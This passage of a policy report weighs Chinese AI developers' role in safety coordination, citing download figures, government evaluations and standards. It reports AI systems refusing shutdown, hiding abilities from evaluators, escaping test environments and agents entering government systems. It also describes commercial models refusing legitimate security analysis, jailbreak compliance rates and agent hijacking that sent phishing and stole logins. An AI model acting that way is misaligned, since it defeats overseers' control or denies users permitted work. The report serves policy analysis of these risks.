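Qwen's lead has since grown. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* reported about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the site that year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, also gives a cumulative total of more than 3 billion across Hugging Face and other platforms. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads,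 passing Meta, Google* (2026) attributes the 3 billion to the previous six months alone, which appears to be a mistake.

Counts of derivatives vary just as much by source. Constellation Research quotes the August report as listing 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Rai reports Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. Even by the lower count, people outside China have built a great deal on Alibaba's work, and a better safeguard in the next Qwen model would not change any of those existing derivatives.

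American companies use Chinese models in their products. Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times in November 2026 that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. Airbnb said that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved service providers in the United States.

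### Why download counts overstate influence

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a company launching a product or from an automated test that fetches the same file every time a programmer changes some code. Coding agents add to the traffic, and Hugging Face attributes tens of millions of requests to them, though many are searches or uploads. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

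Very small models also inflate the download totals. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The smallest of the six has 0.6 billion parameters, and according to Hugging Face, people use models of roughly that size for search, tagging and processing documents. Such models are unlikely to give an attacker much help. If a coalition got Alibaba to agree to test every small Qwen model, the tests would therefore address very little of the danger, even though they would cover a very large number of downloads.

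Download counts also depend on how the data are cleaned. Praas and colleagues report more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone. Lambert and Brand's figures imply fewer than 800 million for the entire Qwen family from late 2023 to the end of January 2026. Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from their older data, which probably explains part of the difference.

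Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once and then serve millions of customers from that copy, and many users in China download from other sites, such as ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic within about a month of its December 2025 release, without a matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures agree on the overall trend. That seems right for which country's models people choose, but the measures agree much less on how much any one model matters.

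Token counts are a better guide to harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bad advice to customers, because they measure how much a model is used. However, OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they have chosen a marketplace that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. Popularity hardly matters for deliberate misuse because an attacker needs only one copy of a model. An unpopular model with strong cyber skills could therefore do more damage than a small Qwen model with a hundred million downloads.

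### What evaluators found about the safeguards

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* described the first large government comparison of Chinese and American safeguards. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

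CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This failure harms people who use the model honestly, so they have good reason to want it fixed.

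CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than through the company's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. The results therefore apply to people who download the models and could differ for those who use DeepSeek's service. CAISI also isn't neutral, since its mandate includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as presentation.

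CAISI's next published evaluations contain less information about safeguards. In late 2025, CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's capability and censorship, and in May CAISI (2026) reported capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither evaluation reported how often the model complied with harmful requests.

The best evidence of improvement comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. All 31 public hijacking attacks failed, but GLM-5.2 resisted tailored attacks less well than closed American models did.

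GLM-5.2 did worse when requests didn't state a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology results provide little evidence about whether Zhipu had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

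CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on, because the public uses them that way, but tested GLM-5.2 without added classifiers, because anyone who downloads the weights gets it that way. Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models therefore comes from publishing the weights, and part from Zhipu's training choices. A coalition that persuaded Zhipu to change its training, but not to stop publishing weights, could close only the second part. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, so its results are a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model.

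AISI measured how quickly dangerous cyber skills reach models that anyone can download. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

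Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but did not keep refusing. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other capabilities, such as biology.

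The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20.

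American safeguards can be bypassed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers found a way around the protections of every system they examined. Closed models have the advantage that their developers can respond, for example by blocking a new jailbreak or banning an attacker.

### What membership would change

Stricter refusal training at DeepSeek or Moonshot would stop some casual misuse by people who use the models unmodified, but it would do little against skilled attackers, who can remove the refusals. A coalition that mainly brought DeepSeek's 94% down to the American 8% would improve that figure far more than it improved protection against serious misuse.

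Resistance to hijacking is a more promising target for influence. A company that builds a customer service agent on Qwen wants the agent to ignore an attacker's instructions, so it has no reason to remove the training that makes it do so. Better training at Alibaba could therefore improve many products, unless later fine-tuning accidentally weakened its effect. But developers have a commercial reason to fix this problem whether or not they take part in safety coordination. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in CAISI's test, although Zhipu had not joined the Frontier Model Forum. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, which may have contributed, but one firm's progress is not enough to show whether coordination makes a difference.

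A coalition could have more influence through data filtering and testing before release. Zhipu published no results of its own on safeguards or security for GLM-5.2, so a membership rule requiring such tests would at least have added information. The rule would add less if Chinese developers' own safety frameworks already cover these tests. Filtering would have to begin with the next model, and an outsider could not easily confirm that a developer had done it.

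Restraint by one firm might achieve little. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27. If Zhipu had belonged to a coalition and withheld GLM-5.2 because of its cyber capabilities, attackers would still have had a more capable open-weight model about six weeks later. If Moonshot had been the only member and had withheld Kimi K3, attackers would still have had GLM-5.2, and the benefit would have been the difference between 17 steps and 11.

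A delay by both firms would have mattered more. The best open-weight alternative might then have been DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did considerably worse on the simulated network. A three-month delay could have substantially extended the four to seven months that defenders had to prepare. To achieve this, a coalition would need all the leading Chinese developers to join and commit to actually delaying releases. That commitment would hurt them, since Hugging Face finds that open-model developers lose users quickly when they stop releasing new versions.

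OpenAI and Meta, two Western members of the Frontier Model Forum, have also published model weights. The Forum's membership criteria do not prohibit this, so a Chinese developer could meet every requirement and continue to publish. Even if it stopped, many users would switch to American open models. Demand for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is already strong. Lambert and Brand found that six months after its release, it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

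Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related objection in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). He doubts that limits on American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere once such models are freely available. The same reasoning applies to limits on a single Chinese developer. It is weaker against limits on every developer near the frontier, because no equally capable free model would then be available as a substitute.

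Exclusion therefore gives up less influence than one would expect from the adoption figures, and the loss depends on the developer and the risk. A coalition with Alibaba as its only Chinese member would cover most downloads of Chinese models and could make many ordinary products safer. To slow the spread of dangerous cyber skills, it would need Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose largest models matter more for misuse.

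### Hosts, disclosure rules and government testing

Some of this influence doesn't require any Chinese members. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosts. Governments or customers could require companies that host Chinese models to screen requests, keep records and ban abusive users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence that allows other companies to run it, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An American host could add protections that Moonshot left out.

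Airbnb's policy of using only approved American hosts shows that such conditions are practical for an ordinary business. But the policy's stated purpose was to keep data and operations separate and protected, and the same arrangement would prevent misuse only if the hosts also screened for it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall also interviewed, argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The companies that deploy models control these things, wherever the models come from.

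Hosting rules would not reach an attacker who runs the model on rented chips, because the company renting out the chips may not know what is running on them. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers. Strict screening could also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models. They refused some of the work, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. Unless hosts had a way to recognise legitimate security researchers, screening would drive those researchers to run models privately.

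The disclosure rule under discussion in Washington is less suited to preventing misuse. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on those models without imposing new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

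Disclosure might lead some companies to switch models, and it would help customers and investigators find affected products if someone discovered a flaw in Qwen. But criminals would not disclose which models they use. The rule as described also depends on a model's origin rather than its resistance to attack, so Zhipu would gain nothing from having made GLM-5.2 harder to hijack. A requirement to publish security test results for models from any country would give developers more reason to improve.

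Government testing could replace part of what a coalition would learn from Chinese members, but the US government has apparently decided to leave open-weight models out of its new testing programme. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes a closed White House meeting on August 4, 2026. Officials told American AI companies there that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested under the administration's safety framework, according to unnamed people familiar with the meeting. At the time of the report, the administration had not published the framework and might keep it private.

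The exemption probably does less harm than it first appears to. The testing programme is voluntary, so Chinese developers could have declined to take part anyway. The administration's AI Action Plan separately instructs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI can download published weights without anyone's permission. The loss is a regular way to ask for access before release, when the results could still affect the developer's decision.

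Outsiders can sometimes test a model before its weights are published, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and the British and American institutes released their findings on July 23. They could run only a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had no power to stop the release. They had no such opportunity with GLM-5.2, as CAISI's assessment came out about three weeks after the weights did. A coalition could ask Chinese members to leave a fixed period between launching a model and publishing its weights. Anyone could check compliance by comparing the two public dates, but governments could ask for the same commitment without admitting the firms to any coalition.

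## Common standards for testing and risk thresholds

If a coalition asked Chinese developers to test their models before release, it would also have to agree with them on what the results mean. A common standard specifies which dangerous capabilities developers test for, how hard testers try to draw them out, which results trigger which safeguards, and who checks the work. Developers who agree on only some of these can publish results that look alike but can't be compared.

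The amount of effort testers make can greatly change a result. A model with a 10% chance of passing a single trial has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten trials. Testers can also improve a model's performance by giving it better tools or removing its refusals.

### How two models can both be "below threshold"

Thresholds differ even more than test methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several developers' rules. For biological and chemical risks, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Another developer's limit depended on whether a model could "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario.

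Suppose one model could guide somebody through making a pathogen but refuses 97% of restricted questions. Its 3% answer rate is below a threshold like xAI's. A second model answers half of the restricted questions, but only with information found in textbooks. It is below the other kind of threshold because it cannot enable a complete scenario. Both developers can truthfully report "below threshold", but the first model becomes dangerous as soon as somebody removes its refusals, which is easy with open weights. The second would be of little use to an attacker with or without refusals.

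A regulator who saw only the two reports could not tell which model was which. A Chinese developer's absence from the group that writes the standard matters if it leads to more reports that nobody can compare. Western developers already produce some reports with this problem.

### What Western and Chinese developers have promised

The nearest thing to a common standard is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

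Some Chinese companies have signed the commitments. Zhipu was among the original 16 signatories, and MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 along with Nvidia and Magic. But each signatory chooses its own risks and thresholds. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who directs the Center for Long-term AI, argued in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that thresholds need to be interoperable. The governments behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement aimed to develop shared thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields, but China was not among them.

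Signatories can also satisfy the Seoul commitments while telling foreigners little. They may withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with trusted parties such as their home governments. Zhipu could therefore share its most worrying results with the Chinese government, but not with American or British testers, and still fully comply.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent and Huawei, but not Moonshot. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says these commitments closely mirror the Seoul commitments. This is true of the general promises, such as attacking one's own models before release to find weaknesses, managing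 risk throughout development, and informing the public about a model's limits. The Chinese text also includes a promise of appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks.

The Chinese commitments, however, leave out the parts of the Seoul commitments that could stop a release. The signatories promised "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not commit to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, publishing a framework by a deadline, or withholding a model. For large models, they prioritized testing reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of this without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

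Official Chinese guidance is more specific about severe dangers. On September 14, 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third edition of its AI safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks, and that users can strip the safeguards from open models, after which nobody can repair every copy at once.

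In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the Chinese document closest to a Western developer's safety framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and developers should suspend the development or release of one that crosses a "red line".

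| Document | Authors or signatories | Dangers covered | How it sets limits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 developers, three of them Chinese | Severe risks, which each developer specifies | Thresholds that each developer chooses | Voluntary |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Mostly unreliable models, insecure data and infrastructure, and uncontrollable agents | Baselines that each company chooses | Voluntary |
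| Framework 3.0, 2026 | TC260, guided by the internet regulator | Cyberattacks, loss of control, illegal content and supply cut-offs, among others | Grades of risk | Guidance that can feed into national standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | A laboratory and a social enterprise | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines | Voluntary |

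The Shanghai document covers nearly the same risks as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TC260's framework overlaps with both on cyberattacks and loss of control. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

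### Where the agreement is thinner than it looks

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. The researchers marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing it, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong on the need for reliable systems and for openness towards users. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on information disclosure and liability.

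The two countries agree most about ordinary product quality, which is discouraging for a safety coalition. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that talks on technical standards cover only commercial product safety and leave out national security. They recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly.

Even where a rating is moderate, testers can be measuring very different things. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of prohibited content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what somebody could already do with the internet. A model that repeats a textbook passage about a toxic chemical might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. The place of biological and chemical weapons in Chinese standards was also uncertain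 at the time. A 2024 TC260 standard on generative AI mentioned them, but a later draft did not.

The study covers documents collected in April 2024, before any of the four in the table existed. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Two authors rated the overlap and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not formally measure how often they agreed. The study found only some Chinese concern about models escaping human control. Framework 3.0 gives that danger much more attention, so the overlap on this subject has probably grown.

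Political content remains a clear difference. Chinese evaluations in the study concentrated more on politically sensitive output than American ones did. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis of Framework 3.0, lists several items absent from American documents, including threats to the state's ideological security and "cognitive warfare". TC260 also counts export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An American coalition could not adopt the whole list, but it could adopt a shared test for cyberattacks without accepting the other items.

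The two sides also differ on publication and enforcement. The Seoul commitments rely on public frameworks, and no institution can punish a signatory that publishes nothing. China relies more on its regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a registration system in which providers of AI services that could influence public opinion file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator. Outlook India reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Chinese developers may therefore test more than they publish, in which case outsiders mainly lack access to the results. A coalition would gain from Chinese members that shared those results, if Beijing let them.

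### Zhipu's record after Seoul

Zhipu is the best available test of what including a Chinese developer achieves. In May 2024 it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such a framework by about the end of 2025, and Zhipu is not among them. The Future of Life Institute's review of November 2025 also suggests that Zhipu had not published one. The review found no public framework for three companies, and only three companies in that edition of the institute's index were missing from METR's list: Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

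All twelve developers on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, ten at the summit and Nvidia and Magic in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories had therefore published a framework. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese companies. If nationality made no difference, all three Chinese companies would fall in this group by chance about 5% of the time. This suggests that nationality may have mattered, but three companies is a very small sample, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the deadline.

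Zhipu does better in the latest independent ratings. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* places Meta fourth, Alibaba sixth and xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, which leaves fifth place for Zhipu. NDTV also places Zhipu eighth and DeepSeek fifth, but it seems to have swapped the two, because the scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also ranks DeepSeek below xAI.

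On that reading, Zhipu ranked above both Chinese companies in the index that had not signed at Seoul, and above two Western signatories, xAI and Mistral. Signing evidently did not guarantee a good record for Western companies either. xAI had published a framework, but Mistral, like Zhipu, had not, so the failure to publish looks less peculiar to Chinese companies.

The ratings have serious limits. Reviewers relied mainly on public information, which puts companies that report privately to a regulator at a disadvantage. According to Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an earlier edition acknowledged that strict Chinese rules might explain why Chinese companies scored worse on Western-style self-governance. Zhipu answered the institute's survey in 2026, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, so part of Zhipu's lead over all four may come from having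 answered. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit developers of open models. The ranks also don't show how far apart two companies are.

Counting published test results doesn't rely on the reviewers' judgement. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for nine of those the results were available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). But many releases may be small models or variants that need little testing, and the companies could have tested others privately. The reported totals also don't separate Seoul signatories from the rest or include Western developers for comparison.

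Zhipu's better rank is weak evidence that signing improved its conduct, because a company that already cared more about safety, or about its reputation abroad, would have been more likely to sign. The US also added Zhipu to the Entity List a month before its framework was due, which may have reduced whatever the company hoped to gain from Western approval.

In this case, a signature with no reward or penalty attached was not enough to get even a document published. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter because a firm must meet its safety criteria before joining. Nobody has yet tested whether a Chinese developer would meet them to become a member.

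### The exception for Huawei

American law has already disrupted standards work once. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, when the company was a major participant in the bodies that write standards for mobile networks. American engineers in those bodies were no longer sure what they could legally tell colleagues from Huawei. Some American companies held back from the discussions while Huawei continued to take part, which weakened American influence in those bodies.

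In June 2020 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. It extended the exception to other organisations on the Entity List in 2022. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Biden administration's exemptions as evidence that the US government remained interested in standards work even while it tightened controls on chips.

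The exception shows that the government can separate standards work from other dealings with a restricted company. It could help with Zhipu, which is on the same list, but it covers only technology under the lighter export controls and standards intended for publication. Engineers could use it to discuss how to run and report a cyber evaluation, but not to give Zhipu an unpublished method for defeating a model's safeguards.

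Telecommunications also differs from AI because phones from different makers must work on the same network, so Huawei's competitors needed a standard that Huawei would also follow. An AI model works regardless of which safety test its developer used. American developers can therefore write safety standards without Chinese participants and without losing customers, so exclusion harms them less than it harmed telecommunications companies. It mainly inconveniences people who have to compare models from both countries.

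### Rival standards in third countries

South Koreans use American frontier models and Chinese open-weight models side by side, according to OhmyNews. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, concentrates on ten areas of use, such as healthcare, hiring and lending. The OhmyNews analysis contrasts this with an American focus on how powerful a model is and a Chinese focus on what an AI system does, and warns that South Korea may end up adopting standards written by others.

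A Korean hospital choosing between Zhipu's GLM and an American model could not tell which was safer if one developer reported a grade under Chinese guidance and the other reported a result under its own framework. The hospital could pay for its own tests, or the government could run them, as British and American testers have done with Chinese models. Countries without a testing institute would have to rely on someone else's judgement.

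Both sides are trying to influence the rules that such countries will use. In September 2026, OpenAI urged the US government to work through CAISI and with other countries on global technical standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). TC260's framework gives the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai a leading role in international cooperation and supports aligning technical standards across countries. Also in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the United Nations to play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

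Most of what either side has produced so far is guidance or voluntary pledges, so most of the costs of a split would come later. Including Chinese developers would prevent only some of those costs. China would keep its own rules on political content whatever its developers agreed abroad, and any company selling in China would still have to meet them. Joint work could at most spare third countries a second set of tests for shared dangers such as cyberattacks.

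### Would Chinese members weaken a common standard?

The main objection to Chinese participation is that it would make the standard worse. Chinese companies might argue for easier tests to protect their open-weight releases, or promote their government's priorities. The second worry has some basis in TC260's framework, which was written under the internet regulator's guidance and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. OhmyNews reports that an appendix also makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI.

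The damage a reluctant member can do depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose four developers would accept a testing standard of strictness 4 and a Chinese developer would accept only 2. If the four exclude it, they apply 4 and it applies 2. If they admit it and require unanimity, the common standard is 2. The four might then relax to that level, which would make everyone less safe. Or they could treat the common standard as a minimum and keep their stricter internal rules, losing nothing and gaining comparable test results. If a majority could decide, the standard would be 4, but the Chinese developer might leave rather than comply.

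For risks that depend on the least careful developer, admitting the reluctant firm under a unanimity rule is no worse than excluding it, because the lowest level is 2 either way. But a general drop from 4 to 2 would matter a great deal for harms that add up across all users. A coalition could reduce this danger by stating that its standard is a minimum and publishing which members exceed it.

Other members could resist an attempt to steer standards towards political goals more easily than an attempt to weaken them quietly. They would notice a proposal to grade models on ideological content and could vote it down, but they might not notice that a cyber evaluation allowed too few attempts or gave the model poor tools. But Western members have the same commercial reason to prefer easy tests, and Axios described a general retreat from safety pledges in its report on an index dominated by Western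 companies. Review by outside evaluators would guard against weak tests from any member.

Separating measurement from thresholds would remove much of the remaining conflict. Developers could agree on how to run a test and report its result, while each government or company decided what result was acceptable. The British simulation of a network attack already works this way, because the number of steps a model completes means the same in Beijing, Seoul and Washington. Chinese engineers can use such methods without joining the group that wrote them, so exclusion does little harm here unless Chinese developers refuse to adopt tests they did not help design.

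## Information about incidents and vulnerabilities

Publishing a test method does little harm, but publishing a warning that attackers are exploiting a particular flaw can do a lot, because other attackers can learn where to look before the flaw is fixed. Developers therefore tend to send such warnings privately to a few people they trust. Chinese engineers can copy most of what the Frontier Model Forum publishes, but they don't have access to these private warnings.

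### From detection to action

An incident report has to pass through five steps before it prevents any harm, and the first is detection. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for odd behaviour, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their own copies. So Zhipu would often have to learn about misuse of GLM from a host or a victim.

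The developer then has to classify the incident by working out what happened and how serious it is. The same traces on a server might come from a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent acting outside its task. Shared scales help with this. For example, the Forum's public system for rating jailbreaks lets one company tell another that a new technique is severe without describing it.

Before sending a report, the developer removes sensitive detail, such as customers' names and any steps that would let a reader repeat the attack. The report still needs enough detail for the recipient to act on the problem. The developer then sends it, often after lawyers have checked the antitrust and export rules.

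Finally, the recipient has to act, perhaps by fixing software, banning an account or holding back a model. This is easier for a company that has decided in advance what to do. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that Zhipu and Concordia AI are preparing a three-zone scheme. Developers would publish green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages with access for vetted researchers, and suspend the release of red-zone models until a review was complete. Such a scheme could help a company act on a warning about a dangerous capability.

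Suppose, for illustration, that 100 serious incidents happen in a year. Developers detect half of them and classify four-fifths of those correctly. They can make three-quarters of the resulting reports safe to send without losing the useful part, which leaves 30. If a perfect channel delivers all 30 and recipients act on half, they act on 15 incidents. A Chinese developer that could have acted on 5 of these using public sources could act on 10 more as a member. If developers detected every incident, the total would rise from 15 to 30. Real rates would differ but would multiply in the same way, so poor detection limits how many incidents recipients can act on, however good the channel is.

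### Four kinds of information

People use "incident" for several things that are not equally dangerous to share.

| Content | What a Chinese developer outside the channel misses | What members miss from Chinese developers | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system's unauthorized action | A reason to check its own agents for the same failure | Failures of Chinese agents, including those found in private tests | Usually low once the developer has contained the system |
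| A vulnerability | Time to fix its software or prepare for a new jailbreak | Flaws that Chinese engineers find first | High until a fix is in place |
| A misuse campaign | Signs that help it recognise the same attackers | The attackers' activity on Chinese services | High if the recipient has ties to the attacker |
| A dangerous capability found in testing | A reason to test its next model for the same ability | Notice of what a model can do before anyone can download it | Depends on how much the report says about producing the ability |

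Much of the information about incidents is already public. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, similar reports followed about other laboratories, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Developers build and test agents in similar ways, so Alibaba could treat these reports as a reason to check its own agents. If excluded from coordination, it would still miss the early, private accounts of how the failures happened.

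A vulnerability found at one AI company can matter to others because they use much of the same software. A flaw in a popular free program for running models can expose both Moonshot and Meta, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Early warning of a jailbreak is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can only make the next version more resistant.

The value of sharing information about a misuse campaign depends largely on who is behind it. A gang that loses its accounts at OpenAI can move to DeepSeek's cheaper service, so both companies would gain from sharing what they know about it. But Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. If Anthropic had privately warned Chinese companies during its investigation, the warning could have reached the attackers.

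Notice of dangerous capabilities would be most useful to members if it came before a Chinese developer published a model's weights. The British and American institutes had only days to examine Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights. If Moonshot had told other developers about worrying results from its own tests, they could have warned the people who defend likely targets. However, membership doesn't guarantee that a developer will run such tests or be willing to report bad results.

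### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Forum's March 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Misuse campaigns mostly fit under threats, but unauthorized actions by agents, the kind of incident that worried governments most in 2026, have no obvious category. If an agent gets out of a test environment, its developer could report the gap as a vulnerability or the agent's skill as a capability of concern, but could also treat the episode as an internal matter.

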